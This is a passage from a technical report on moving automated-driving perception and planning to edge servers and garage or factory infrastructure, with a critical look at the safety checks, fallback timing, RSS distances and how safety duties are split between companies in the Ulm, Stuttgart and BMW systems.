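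Driving on after the connection fails can weaken the case that the car is safe. If the operator argued that the car is safe partly because a human can watch it and help, that argument no longer holds, and the car continues without the evidence that supported the earlier part of the trip. This is a good reason not to finish a half-hour journey, but a much weaker reason not to drive slowly for three minutes to a stopping place. The safety case can treat that short drive as a separate mode, with its own speed limit and tests, and compare its risk with that of standing in traffic until somebody comes. Where there is no acceptable stop within reach, as in a long tunnel or on a bridge, the operator could route cars around the area whenever the connection is doubtful.

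Safe stopping places can fill up when many cars stop at once. A hundred parked cars need about 650 metres of kerb, which is easy to find across a city but hard to find around one blacked-out junction, and a car that cannot communicate with the others cannot know which spaces they are heading for. Waymo could send its cars home in waves because it could still communicate with them. Without a link, the simplest substitute is probably to have each car choose a stopping place from its own map, with some randomness so that they do not all choose the same one.

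All of this assumes that the car can still drive by itself. A car whose planner runs on a server must first switch back to on-board computing, and it can drive slowly to the exit only if its on-board software can take it there.

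## The Ulm experiments with driving functions moved to an edge server

A research group at Ulm University in Germany has built a test car that keeps its driving software on board but lets an edge server do part of the work. If the server or the link fails, the car takes the work back and drives on, which would have been a better option in Wuhan than stopping in the lane.

The remote software is conventional in all of the group's experiments, which move up to three functions to the server. Object tracking follows each nearby road user over time, environment modelling combines those tracks with a map, and trajectory planning works out the car's path and speed. The tracker is a statistical filter and the planner solves an optimisation problem many times a second, and neither was trained on data.

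### Handing a function over and taking it back

*A Generic Service-Oriented Function Offloading Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (Dehler and Buchholz, 2026) describes how a car hands trajectory planning over to an edge server. The car continuously broadcasts its position, and when the server receives the signal, it offers its services. If enough of the planned route lies close to the server, the car's software requests the service and sends the route. The server then checks that it has a map of the route and that the car, at its current speed, will spend enough time inside a marked offloading area. If so, it starts a planner for that car. The car sends its own motion and a list of the objects around it, and the server returns trajectories. The on-board planner switches off only after the first remote trajectory has arrived, so the car has a trajectory to follow throughout the handover.

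If a trajectory arrives more than 50 milliseconds after the server created it, or if more than 100 milliseconds pass between two trajectories, the car restarts its own planner and tells the server to stop. The server also ends the service if the car leaves the area or has sent no position for two seconds.

The group chose these limits after 33 hours of simulation with one to six cars. The longer the permitted gap between messages, the longer the planner stayed on the server. Dehler and Buchholz chose 100 milliseconds to suit the needs of vehicle control, and 50 because the simulated trajectories very probably arrived sooner. They did not derive either limit from a hazard analysis. In 100 milliseconds a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 metres, which could matter far more next to a child on the kerb than on an empty road.

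The 50-millisecond limit also covers only the return trip, from the creation of a trajectory to its arrival. If the uplink slowed down while the downlink stayed fast, a server that kept planning from old data could send trajectories that meet the limit but describe a scene that has changed. The two-second rule would end this, but only after the car had travelled 28 metres. A safer timer would start when the car's sensors captured the data behind each trajectory.

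The group then drove a Mercedes E-Class 15 times through the offloading area, about 220 metres of road, using a 5G connection to a server at a suburban junction. Trajectories took 11.9 milliseconds to arrive on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the 50-millisecond limit was almost 13 standard deviations above the average. If delays followed a bell curve, they would almost never reach that limit, but they did in 2 of the 15 drives, and the car had to take planning back early. The passengers did not notice the switch, which is a good sign for the fallback. However, two forced fallbacks in roughly 3.3 kilometres of offloaded driving are less reassuring, and they show that an average and a standard deviation are a poor guide to the slowest messages.

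Dehler and Buchholz moved the planner to save battery power. On the road, the planner used 116% of one processor core when active and 28% when dormant, and the offloading software added 2.6%. Offloading therefore reduces the car's computing load if it is used for more than about 6% of the driving time. The gain is small because offloading frees less than one core of the car's 64-core processor. The car must also keep that processor for the fallback, so this design saves some electricity but none of the hardware cost that Parsa and colleagues hoped to share across a fleet.

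### Five checks on the server's answers

The group added MUFASA, the local checker in *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services*, to catch answers that arrive on time but are wrong. It covers all three functions, but environment modelling and planning must run on the same computer because they share memory.

Object detection always stays in the car, because sending raw camera, radar and laser data would take too much bandwidth. The car can therefore always compare its own detections with what the server sends. The final steering and braking commands also stay in the car. MUFASA applies up to five checks in order, depending on which functions are remote.

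**Tracks against detections.** When the server does the tracking, the car pairs each track it receives with one of its own detections, minimising the total distance between pairs. The check fails if the average distance exceeds 0.2 metres. This catches ghosts, which are tracks of objects that do not exist, but the average can hide a single error. In a list of 30 tracks, a ghost paired with a stray detection 4 metres away adds only 0.13 metres to the average.

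The check does not look for missing objects, because a detection without a track may be a real car or a false reading, and telling them apart would require the tracking that the vehicle has handed to the server. MUFASA relies on its collision checks to find missing objects indirectly. If the server has overlooked a car, its planner will sooner or later choose a path through it, and one of those checks should detect the conflict.

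The car checks the trajectory against the map by comparing each point with its own route. A point within 0.3 metres of the reference line passes, and a point further away must lie inside the edges of the route.

The car checks the trajectory for collisions with tracked objects over the next 1.8 seconds of travel, or 25 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. It assumes that the objects keep their present speed. To save computing, it ignores objects more than 5 metres from the path and compares exact outlines only for the rest. If the tracks come from the server, the check compares two remotely computed results and will miss a collision with any object absent from the tracks.

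When the car has no current tracks or has found them to be false, it checks its path against raw detections instead. A single detection doesn't include speed, so the car treats every object as stationary. It checks the path as far as its emergency braking distance, and behind another vehicle it also requires a following distance of at least 1.8 seconds.

The last check compares the car's path with a grid map, whose small squares are marked as occupied or free based on radar or laser measurements. The car represents its outline as a row of discs and tests whether any disc would touch an occupied square within the braking distance.

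The two checks that use the braking distance don't include the distance the car travels before it starts to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour and with the group's braking value of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 12 metres. If the server's path leads into a stationary obstacle that only these checks can find, the alarm comes when the obstacle is 12 metres away. If the car then needs 0.319 seconds to start braking, the response time that the group later measured for its on-board software, it hits the obstacle at about 30 kilometres an hour. The car might react faster, since it has already detected the obstacle, but designers could account for the delay by adding the response distance to the checks.

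When any check fails, the car ends all remote services, restarts its local ones, and waits 10 seconds before it offloads again.

### Corrupted maps, missing cars and ghosts

The group tested MUFASA in simulation by attacking the server's data in three ways. One attack gave the remote planner a different map, so that it planned along the wrong road. Another sent empty lists over the tracking channel 100 times a second, which hid all other traffic. The third added nonexistent objects to the lists. The group ran ten scenarios for each attack, with and without MUFASA, and counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or did not reach its destination in time.

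With only the two timers, the car left the road when it followed the wrong map, and it mostly failed to stop behind a leading vehicle when its tracks were empty. With MUFASA, the car stopped using the server before any failure occurred. Ten runs without a failure are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in four.

No attack succeeded in a further test, in which the group ran four scenarios with up to 30 other vehicles and attacked at random with all three methods. The group cut the waiting time after an alarm to 2 seconds to fit in more attacks.

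| Check | Times run | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks against detections | 1,386 | 24 |
| Path against map | 582 | 3 |
| Path against tracks | 216 | 15 |
| Path against raw detections | 76 | 1 |
| Path against grid map | 188 | 0 |

These figures show that the checks overlap usefully, since one may detect an error that another misses. They do not give a detection rate, because the group does not report how many attacks it launched or how many alarms were false. The grid check raised no alarm in 188 runs. It may be redundant, or the earlier checks may already have caught the errors it would have detected. The group plans to study whether it is needed.

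The attacks were also crude, because an empty list and a wrong road differ greatly from the scene that the car detects for itself. MUFASA tests for a collision on the planned path, but a path can be unsafe without causing a collision. For example, a path that passes a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare would touch no outline and stay within the lane, so it could pass all five checks.

### The price in offloading time

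In a separate comparison, the group simulated two similar journeys of just under ten minutes, one with MUFASA and one without. The server planned for 105.1 seconds without MUFASA and 54.9 seconds with it. Remote tracking time fell less, from 53.3 to 42.1 seconds.

The group attributes the loss to critical situations that MUFASA detected. It mentions no attacks in this comparison, so the alarms probably came from ordinary simulated traffic, and some may have been false. Each alarm blocks offloading for at least 10 seconds, so five could account for the missing 50 seconds.

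The checks themselves take almost no computing, raising the offloading software's use of a processor core from 2.1% to 2.3%. But the software runs for the whole journey and saves computing only while a function is remote. Multiplying the group's processor figures by the times gives a net saving of about 27 core-seconds without the checks and about 8 with them (a core-second is one core working for one second). In this run the checks removed roughly 70% of the benefit of offloading. A more careful rule for resuming offloading after an alarm might recover some of it, since a wrong map justifies a longer suspension than a single doubtful track.

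### A safe distance that depends on where the planner runs

MUFASA checks the content of an answer. The group next dealt with the reaction time that offloading adds, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to turn the legal duty of care into conditions that a car can check from moment to moment.

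For two cars driving in the same direction, the rear car must keep at least this gap:

gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

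The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it speeds up the whole time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. The proof assumes the worst behaviour the rule permits from both cars. If they can stop without touching in that case, they can in any milder one.

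The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and the rear car responds within ρ. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) therefore defines ρ as the maximum response time.

Dehler and colleagues noticed that an offloading car's response time depends on whether its planner runs on board or on the server. To measure both times, they placed a dummy object in front of the simulated car and timed the car's reaction 500 times with each setup. For the RSS rules they used the 99th percentile of each set, the 0.319 and 0.450 seconds mentioned earlier.

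For example, suppose both cars drive at 50 kilometres an hour. The rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the braking limits are 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one. With its planner on board, the rear car covers 4.6 metres before braking and 27.6 while braking. The front car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the required gap is 20.1 metres.

| Situation | Response time | Required gap |
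|---|---|---|
| Planner on board | 0.319 s | 20.1 m |
| Switch to a planner in warm standby, then respond | 0.373 s | 21.5 m |
| Switch to an inactive planner, then respond | 0.415 s | 22.6 m |
| Planner on the server | 0.450 s | 23.5 m |

Offloading adds 3.4 metres. The car would cover 1.8 metres of that in the extra time at constant speed. The rest arises because the formula assumes that the car accelerates during that time and then brakes from a higher speed.

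### Safe, guarded and dangerous

Ordinary RSS has two states, safe and dangerous. If the car applied it with the offloaded response time, it would have to return planning to the on-board planner whenever the gap fell below 23.5 metres. That would often be unnecessary, because the on-board planner is faster, and a car that can switch to it quickly needs less room. Dehler and colleagues therefore added a third state, called guarded.

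The situation is safe if the gap is long enough for the offloaded response time. It is guarded if the gap is too short for that but long enough for the car to switch back to local planning and then respond. If the gap is shorter still, the situation is dangerous, and the car takes planning back and brakes. In the example, a gap of 24 metres is safe, 22.5 metres is guarded and 21 metres is dangerous.

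In the guarded state, the server keeps planning, but the car puts its own planner into warm standby. This planner runs at a reduced rate and already has the settings for the braking response, so if the situation becomes dangerous, the car only has to raise the rate. An inactive planner must start up and then receive its new settings. Over three scenarios with ten triggers each, the switch took an average of 54 milliseconds from warm standby and 96 milliseconds from inactive.

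Those 42 milliseconds determine whether the guarded state is of much use. It covers gaps from 21.5 to 23.5 metres with warm standby, but with an inactive planner it would start only at 22.6 metres, so the 22.5-metre gap would be dangerous.

However, the 54 milliseconds is an average, while the response times added to it are 99th percentiles. Half of all switches may take longer, yet the formula treats the sum as an upper limit. The rule for starting to offload also looks too lenient. It tests the gap using the on-board response time, so a car 21 metres behind another can hand over its planner. The next test uses the other two response times, under which the same gap counts as dangerous, so the planner moves straight back to the car. Requiring the full 23.5 metres before offloading would avoid this.

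### Simulations and road drives

The group simulated four scenarios on two-lane roads and two at intersections, and ran each one ten times with three versions of the car. One had only the timers, one added MUFASA and one added the RSS rules. The RSS version usually offloaded for less time than the MUFASA version, especially at intersections, where other vehicles kept making the situation dangerous, but it also spent much less time offloading in dangerous situations. The guarded state lasted 15.5 time steps on average before the situation became dangerous. At ten steps a second, that would be about a second and a half, which is ample time to warm up a planner.

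This comparison favours the RSS version by construction, because the group scored safety with the same rules that this version uses to decide when to stop offloading. The result shows that the software applies the rules correctly and how much they reduce the time spent offloading. Showing that the rules prevent collisions would require counting collisions or near misses, which the group did not do.

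On the road, the car made eight drives on two routes in Ulm with its planner on the server, over a dedicated 5G network. A second vehicle deliberately drove close enough to trigger the guarded and dangerous states. The car went from safe to guarded and back seven times, each time avoiding a needless switch to the fallback. It reached the dangerous state ten times. In six of these it passed through guarded first, so the fallback was already prepared. In the other four it went straight from safe to dangerous, which left no time to prepare. This could happen, for example, when a car cuts in at close range and removes several metres of gap at once.

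On the road, the response time was 0.789 seconds on board and 0.870 seconds offloaded. Both figures include the time taken by real sensors and object detection, plus 0.3 seconds that the group added to make critical situations easier to create. Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that these are not the car's true response times, but consider them adequate for a proof of concept because the difference between the two is what matters.

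But that difference was only 81 milliseconds on the road, compared with 131 in simulation. If the switch from warm standby again took 54 milliseconds, the guarded state covered only the last 27 milliseconds of the difference, compared with 77 in simulation. In the 50-kilometre-an-hour example, it would be 0.8 metres wide instead of 2. With the 96-millisecond switch, the guarded state would disappear, because switching back and responding would take longer than leaving the planner on the server. The benefit of the guarded state therefore depends on a few hundredths of a second, so a safety case would need measurements of these times from the actual car.

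### Whether the 99th percentile is enough

The Ulm software runs about ten cycles a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the response-time limit is set at the 99th percentile, about 360 responses an hour will therefore exceed it.

Dehler and colleagues anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that the car exceeds the value once every ten seconds on average, but reply that the next cycle starts only 0.1 seconds later and will very probably be on time. So they consider the 99th percentile sufficient for their evaluation.

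Even if the next cycle is on time, the formula as the group uses it gives too short a gap after a missed cycle. A car that misses one cycle and responds in the next takes up to 0.550 seconds, which raises the required gap from 23.5 metres to 26.2. The increase is small, so the group could allow for a single miss by adding 0.1 seconds to the response time.

The larger problem is the assumption that late cycles occur independently of one another. The table compares this with a case in which half of all late cycles are followed immediately by another. Both cases have 360 late cycles an hour.

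| Late cycles in a row | Independent delays | Half of late cycles followed by another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | about 4 an hour | 90 an hour |
| 3 or more | one in 28 hours | 45 an hour |
| 10 or more, a full second | practically never | one in 3 hours |

Measurements on mobile networks suggest that long delays cluster. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports delays that stayed high for more than 30 seconds, and Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TARMM*, found recurring delay spikes when a phone moved from one radio cell to another, even with little traffic. The response times behind the 0.450 figure come from a simulated server, so they provide little evidence about either effect.

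The Ulm car would not experience a full second of delay, because its 100-millisecond limit would end the offloading first. However, if the link fails just as the car ahead brakes, the car needs 100 milliseconds to detect the failure, up to 96 to switch to its inactive local planner and 319 to respond. If none of these steps overlap, they take up to 0.515 seconds, which requires a gap of 25.3 metres. A car following at 24 metres would be too close, yet it would have been in the safe state, with its local planner inactive, when the link failed. RSS checks only the traffic, so the three states do not indicate that the network is about to fail. The group wants to add predictions of network quality in later work.

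A late response matters only when something happens in front of the car, so these figures do not imply 360 near-collisions an hour. The formula also includes a safety margin. In the offloaded example, it assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. If the rear car brakes at 8, like the car in front, it can take 1.1 seconds to respond and still stop in time with a gap of 23.5 metres. That margin depends on good brakes and a dry road, and much of it would be lost on a wet one.

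The failure-rate formula for the camera system in the first section gives a rough idea of what is left to prove. Suppose that the car ahead brakes near its limit once in 100 hours of driving and that 1 response in 100 is late. Both then happen together once in 10,000 hours. To meet the weak end of SIL 3, no more than 1 in 1,000 of those coincidences may end in harm. The target is demanding, but engineers could address it with harder braking or a longer gap. The calculation assumes that late responses are no more common during emergencies than at other times. However, Dehler and colleagues note that dense traffic increases delays, and cars also brake hard in dense traffic.

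The sample is too small to settle the matter. With 500 runs, the 99th percentile depends on the five slowest, and a delay that affects 1 run in 500 has a 37% chance of not appearing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about accidents, noting that a system that fails once in N hours has a substantial chance of getting through N test hours without a failure.

Other groups set stricter limits. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks, which at ten cycles a second would still leave 36 late cycles an hour. Its developers chose not to go higher because the benchmark already runs for about a day and a higher percentile would require more samples. Parsa and colleagues set an even stricter queueing limit of 1 in 100,000.

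Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose a better way to choose the percentile, which is to derive it from the failure rate that the safety goal tolerates. Because some responses will still be late, they also want the software to detect that a deadline is about to be missed while the computation is still running, and to guarantee computing time for the fallback ahead of everything else. The Ulm car has a fallback and a timer, but the Ulm group has not shown that the fallback always gets its computing time when the on-board computer is busy.

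### From one test car to a safety case

All of this evidence comes from one group, which wrote the software, ran the server and designed the tests. The group made 23 road drives, 15 with the timers and 8 with the RSS rules, and tested MUFASA only in simulation. It compared MUFASA and the RSS rules as alternatives and did not report a car that used both, although they protect against different errors. The RSS rules would not detect a wrong map that leads the car off an empty road, and MUFASA does not account for the longer response time.

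The effect of load is also uncertain. In the simulations with several cars, the average delay rose with the number of cars, and with six cars the planner spent less time on the server. The computer running the simulation was near its limit by then, so the group could not tell how much of this the network and server had caused.

The results also do not carry over directly to learned driving models, which may tolerate less delay. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated cars steered by such models completed at least 91% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 the cars completed at most 8% of their routes. Offloading added 131 milliseconds in the Ulm simulations, which is between the 100 these cars could handle and the 150 at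 which collisions rose. Another learned model, in *SWIFT* (2026), degraded more gradually, with a driving score of 50 out of 100 at half a second of delay and 11 at a full second. Delay tolerance would therefore need to be measured for each model.

Remote computing can also shorten the response time if the server is much faster than the car's computer. In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) simulated emergency braking with learned object detectors. The largest detector took 29 milliseconds on a server and 126 on a vehicle computer, so the server was faster even after a typical network round trip of 22 milliseconds. Because the server could run a larger model, it also detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier. At the 99th percentile of network delay and beyond, however, a truck at 64 kilometres an hour braked too late.

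The Ulm design can tolerate slow responses because the car can drive without the server. The group assumes that the on-board software can handle every driving situation by itself, and the fallback is safe only if that assumption holds. Unlike the remote helpers in San Francisco, this fallback is on board every car, so a thousand cars can fall back at once without forming a queue.

A car that offloads because it cannot run the large model itself would be in a different position. One option is to give the remote model less to do. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cloud model advises on manoeuvres such as lane changes, while a smaller model, the controls and emergency braking stay in the car. In simulations, the car requested advice only when its own assessment of the traffic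 called for it. It completed as many tasks as a car that requested advice at regular intervals and made 54% fewer requests, but its lane changes took longer.

If the remote model does the driving, the car has to switch to a weaker planner in the middle of a manoeuvre that the stronger one began. The RSS formula accounts for how quickly the weaker planner responds, but not for whether it can finish the manoeuvre. The Ulm group has not tested such a switch.

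## Driverless cars guided by the garage or factory around them

The Ulm car can always go back to driving itself, but in the P6 parking garage at Stuttgart Airport, computers in the building handle perception and planning, and a car that loses contact with them stops. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz developed this system, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved it for commercial use in 2022.

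Bosch's *World first* describes how customers use the service. Drivers book a space in an app, leave the car in a drop-off area and start the parking from their phone once everyone has got out. The system checks that the route is clear and notifies the driver that the garage has taken control. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the lane and its surroundings, and the car turns the information it receives into driving manoeuvres, including on ramps between floors. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops until the route is clear. The driver later summons the car to a pick-up area in the same way.

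The two companies had run a similar service since 2019 in the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum. Mercedes-Benz's *World first* (2019) announced the regional authority's special permit for that service, which covered development vehicles. The KBA's approval extended to customers' own cars, at first certain S-Class and EQS models built since July 2022. It is based on a 2021 German law that permits Level 4 driving. Bosch planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide within a few years. It is unclear how many it has equipped, or how much customers have used the Stuttgart service since.

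### Who drives

ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, covers such systems in ISO 23374-1, which applies to Level 4 driving of unoccupied cars within a prescribed part of a parking facility. In Type 1 systems the car does most of the driving task, in Type 2 the garage does most of it, and in Type 3 they share it. Bosch's description of the Stuttgart system fits Type 2. Japan's industry ministry, METI, traces Type 3 to a demonstration project in Japan.

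The KBA's approval file is not public, but *Automated Valet Parking Systems* describes in detail how a Type 2 system can work. The VDA, the German car industry's association, published this recommendation in March 2023 so that cars and garages from different makers could work together. Many of the recommendation's terms come from Bosch, so the Stuttgart system may resemble the one it describes.

The recommendation allows three ways of steering the car. The garage can send a path and the car's current position, and the car follows the path with its own controller. It can instead send acceleration and steering commands, preferably at least ten times a second, because every correction then has to pass through the garage. Or it can add target positions to those commands, which lets the car correct small errors itself.

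### From handover to parked

Under the VDA's procedure, a parking trip goes as follows.

1. The user confirms in the app that no people or animals are in the car. The car maker's servers and the garage operator's servers have already checked that the garage accepts this type of car, and they agree on a version of the interface.
2. The car maker's server wakes the car over the mobile network. The car connects to the garage by Wi-Fi or 5G, and each side checks the other's digital certificate.
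3. The garage sends the car a code, and the car flashes it with its turn signals. This proves that the car the garage sees is the one it is talking to. The shortest code takes 3.4 seconds.
4. The garage works out the time on the car's safety clock and repeats this every 100 milliseconds. The car confirms its type, from which the garage looks up its dimensions and braking distance.
5. The car checks that its doors, windows and boot are closed, that it has enough energy for 30 minutes or 5 kilometres, and that it has no critical faults.
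6. The garage sends a first "driving permission", which sets limits on direction, speed and steering and has an expiry time. The car may now start its engine, and the garage becomes responsible for any damage its movement causes, provided the car obeys the interface's rules.
7. The garage guides the car to the space and keeps renewing the permission. The car then secures itself with its parking gear or brake, reports this and disconnects.

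The driving commands, which determine where the car goes, are separate from the permissions, which determine only whether it may keep moving. The path planner can therefore be complicated. Every permission carries a checksum calculated partly from the flashed code, so a car will reject a permission meant for a neighbouring car.

The car has, in the first section's terms, a local checker, which can detect that the car is going too fast, turning too sharply or using an old permission. The recommendation does not require the car to look for obstacles with its own sensors, so the checker would not notice that the garage had allowed the car to drive into a pedestrian.

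### When the permissions stop

The garage renews the permission every 100 milliseconds, and the car checks it at least every 20 milliseconds. If the permission is about to expire and no new one has arrived, the car brakes as hard as it can. If a valid permission arrives within 10 seconds, the car may drive on. Otherwise it ends the trip, switches on its warning lights and stays where it is.

The permission expires one second after the garage's sensors start measuring the scene, so the car can never act on measurements more than a second old. The Ulm design lacked this safer timer.

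| Use of the second | Time |
|---|---|
| Garage senses, computes and allows for clock error | up to 650 ms |
| Message crosses the network | up to 30 ms |
| Car processes the permission and can start braking | up to 200 ms |
| Left for driving on this permission | 120 ms |

At the system's top speed of 10 kilometres an hour, the car covers 2.8 metres in that second. The VDA's guideline allows another 1.5 metres for braking, so if a pedestrian appears at the moment the network fails, the car stops within about 4.3 metres. If the network is working, the garage can forbid driving at once, and the car stops within about 3.9 metres.

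If every step takes its full allotted time, one lost message leaves the car without a permission for 80 milliseconds, and it starts to brake. The garage can avoid this by computing faster. The VDA assigns no integrity level to this speed requirement, since a slow garage only causes unnecessary stops. But setting the expiry time correctly needs SIL 2, because a permission that lasts too long could kill someone.

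The formula for that expiry time appears to contain a misprint. It adds the age of the sensor data, but the surrounding definitions only make sense if the garage subtracts it. A garage that followed the formula literally would usually send permissions that expire more than a second ahead. The car would then stop, because a separate rule requires it to reject any permission that expires that far ahead.

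### BMW's factories

BMW uses the same idea to move newly built cars. In July 2022, it started a pilot at its Dingolfing plant in Germany with Seoul Robotics and Embotech, a Swiss company. According to The Asia Business Daily's *BMW to Pilot 'Autonomous Driving in Production Plants' with Seoul Robotics*, Seoul Robotics supplied software that detects and classifies objects in data from fixed lidar sensors (laser scanners), while planning software sent driving commands to the cars by radio. In MotorwayAmerica's *BMW pilot project*, BMW's project manager Sascha Andree describes the car itself as "more or less blind".

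By late 2024 the pilot had become part of normal production. BMW Group's *High tech in production* reports that cars in Dingolfing drive themselves more than a kilometre from two assembly halls, through a short test course, to the finishing area. The environment model and movement planner run outside the car, on a cloud architecture, so the system works whatever optional equipment the car has. BMW was also using it in Leipzig and planned to extend it across its plants. TechNode's *Chinese lidar sensors are enabling autonomous driving in BMW plants* (2025) still describes the system at Dingolfing in February 2025.

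The perception software now comes from a different supplier. Hesai, which makes the lidar sensors, says that Outsight's software tracks the car and the obstacles around it, and that Embotech provides the whole system. A clean interface makes such a change possible, but the evidence that the old software could find a person lying on the floor doesn't apply to the new software, which needs its own.

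The legal route also differed. Stuttgart had to go through the KBA because the garage takes customers' registered cars. BMW's cars are still products on private ground, and the company treated the system as machinery. Robotics & Automation News (2024) reported its CE certification. A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it, and for most kinds of machinery the maker may carry out the assessment itself. BMW's safety argument is not public, so the evidence it gave for the perception software is unknown.

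The factory is an easier case in one respect, because BMW builds the cars, runs the site and employs most of the people who walk there. It can train those employees and keep them out of the lane. In a public garage, different companies build the cars and run the site, and anyone may walk in.

### Dividing the work between companies

Engineers have three established ways to divide safety work between organisations.

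ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a development interface agreement when a customer and a supplier develop something together. The agreement records who performs each safety activity, who approves the result and which documents they exchange. This suits a car maker buying a brake controller better than a car maker working with a garage, because the garage is not its supplier and neither can instruct the other. The VDA, the German automotive industry association, also wants the two sides to follow different standards, IEC 61508 for the garage and ISO 26262 for the car.

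The VDA recommendation adapts the idea to two companies of equal standing. Each does its own hazard analysis, then they compare the analyses and document the differences. They split the permitted rate of dangerous failures. Each must let the other inspect its security concept and attack test results, and must report breaches without delay.

ISO 26262 also lets a supplier develop a component, called a safety element out of context, before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions, for example about speed or temperature, and whoever installs the component must check that they hold. Cars and garages are likewise developed without knowledge of every garage or car they will work with, because a car sold this year may visit a garage that opens in 2030. The garage checks its assumptions about each car by confirming the vehicle type in step 4.

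An assumption-guarantee contract makes the division more exact. Each party promises a result under stated conditions, in the form "if A holds, I ensure G". The overall claim follows only if every condition is either promised by another party or an established fact about the site. Before the system is built, engineers can check the contract for conditions that nobody has promised or established.

Such a contract must also remain valid through updates. The VDA changes a secret number in the checksum whenever a safety-related rule changes, so if a car and a garage apply different versions, the checksums don't match and the car will not move. This protects the interface, but it would not detect that the garage had installed a new perception model.

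### No collision with a pedestrian

The table expresses this goal as contracts. The figures and most of the duties come from the VDA, but the contract format is illustrative.

| Party | Ensures | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker | The car brakes when its permission expires or it breaks a limit (ASIL B), never exceeds 10 km/h (ASIL C), and stops from that speed within 1.5 m | The garage permits driving only when the way is clear, and the floor is level and grips well |
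| Garage system maker | The garage permits movement only if the car could stop before reaching a person (SIL 2) | The braking distance is correct, the sensors have light and a clear view, and the car has the outline of its type |
| Site operator | Lighting above 20 lux, a sound floor, clear driveways, working stop buttons, and staff to move stranded cars | The system maker has said what the sensors need |
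| Network provider | Coverage without gaps, and delivery within 30 ms nearly always | The site operator reports building work that could block the signal |

The system treats the network link as a black channel, meaning that its safety does not rely on the link, so the network provider does not have to make any safety guarantees. The provider could still put the garage out of service, but should not be able to cause an unsafe situation.

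The garage system maker has the hardest duty. If the network fails, about 1.8 seconds pass between the first measurement and the car coming to a stop. A pedestrian walks about 2.5 metres in that time, and a running child may cover more than 5. The garage therefore has to track people who are still well to the side of the lane. Where a pillar or a parked van could hide someone, it can lower the speed limit in the permission. At 5 kilometres an hour, the car stops within about 2 metres.

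No contract can guarantee that there will be no collisions. The recommendation, following ISO 23374, accepts that a system may hit someone who steps out from a hidden spot too late for a human driver to stop, or who jumps in front of the car to test it. The one-second limit is based on the recommendation's benchmark, an experienced and attentive driver.

The written rules do not assign anyone to allow for slopes. The car maker measures the braking distance on level ground. The rule for the garage covers a slippery floor but not slopes, although the Stuttgart cars use ramps. If the brakes deliver only the force implied by the VDA's guideline, a car going down a 17% ramp needs about 40 centimetres more to stop, and that distance has to be added to the calculation.

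Two passages differ on how a car restarts after an emergency stop. In one, the car resumes by itself once the reason for the stop has gone. The other, which the VDA took from ISO 23374, requires human interaction before automated driving can resume. Restarting automatically is sensible if the car stopped because a message arrived a tenth of a second late, but a person ought to look first if it stopped because somebody fell in front of it. The car maker and the system maker would need to agree on which stops require a person to look.

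The user also has duties. A bicycle rack on the back makes the car longer than the length the garage system uses, and the only safeguard the VDA requires against this is a notice in the app.

### How much of the perception is learned

The remote part at Stuttgart and in BMW's plants is software that perceives and plans, with people on hand for exceptions. How much of this software uses machine learning is not public. According to Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking*, the garage uses cameras to detect lanes and obstacles, a first for Bosch's valet parking. Software that recognises objects in camera images or classifies them in lidar data usually relies on machine learning, so both systems probably have learned components, but this does not show that safety depends on them.

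The recommendation assigns SIL 2 to preventing collisions, which at its least strict allows one dangerous failure per million hours. The garage issues 36,000 permissions an hour to each moving car, so no more than 1 in 36 billion may cause a dangerous failure. If a car moves for six minutes per visit, the limit is one such failure in 10 million visits. To demonstrate this rate by trial alone, with 95% confidence, a garage would need about 30 million visits without a dangerous failure, which would take more than 80 years at 1,000 visits a day.

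The evidence must therefore come from the design, and fixed sensors help somewhat. A camera on the ceiling always sees the same lane, so software can compare the current image with one of the empty lane and stop the car if anything has changed, without having to tell a child from a suitcase. Several sensors can watch the same spot, and a detection by any one of them could be enough to stop the car. Most importantly, false alarms do little harm in a garage, unlike on a public road, so designers can make the detectors very sensitive.

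An argument like this could support a high integrity level even if a learned model also classifies objects and plans around them. It is not known whether Bosch or BMW used such an argument. If a learned detector alone decides that the lane is clear, its maker would need the kind of evidence that hardly anyone can produce, as discussed in the first section.

### What a public road takes away

The approvals depended on conditions that the site provides, and low speed is probably the most valuable of them. With the same one-second limit and braking, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 37 metres to stop instead of 4.3. A roadside system would have to guarantee that nobody can enter a strip almost nine times as long, including from any driveway or gap between parked cars.

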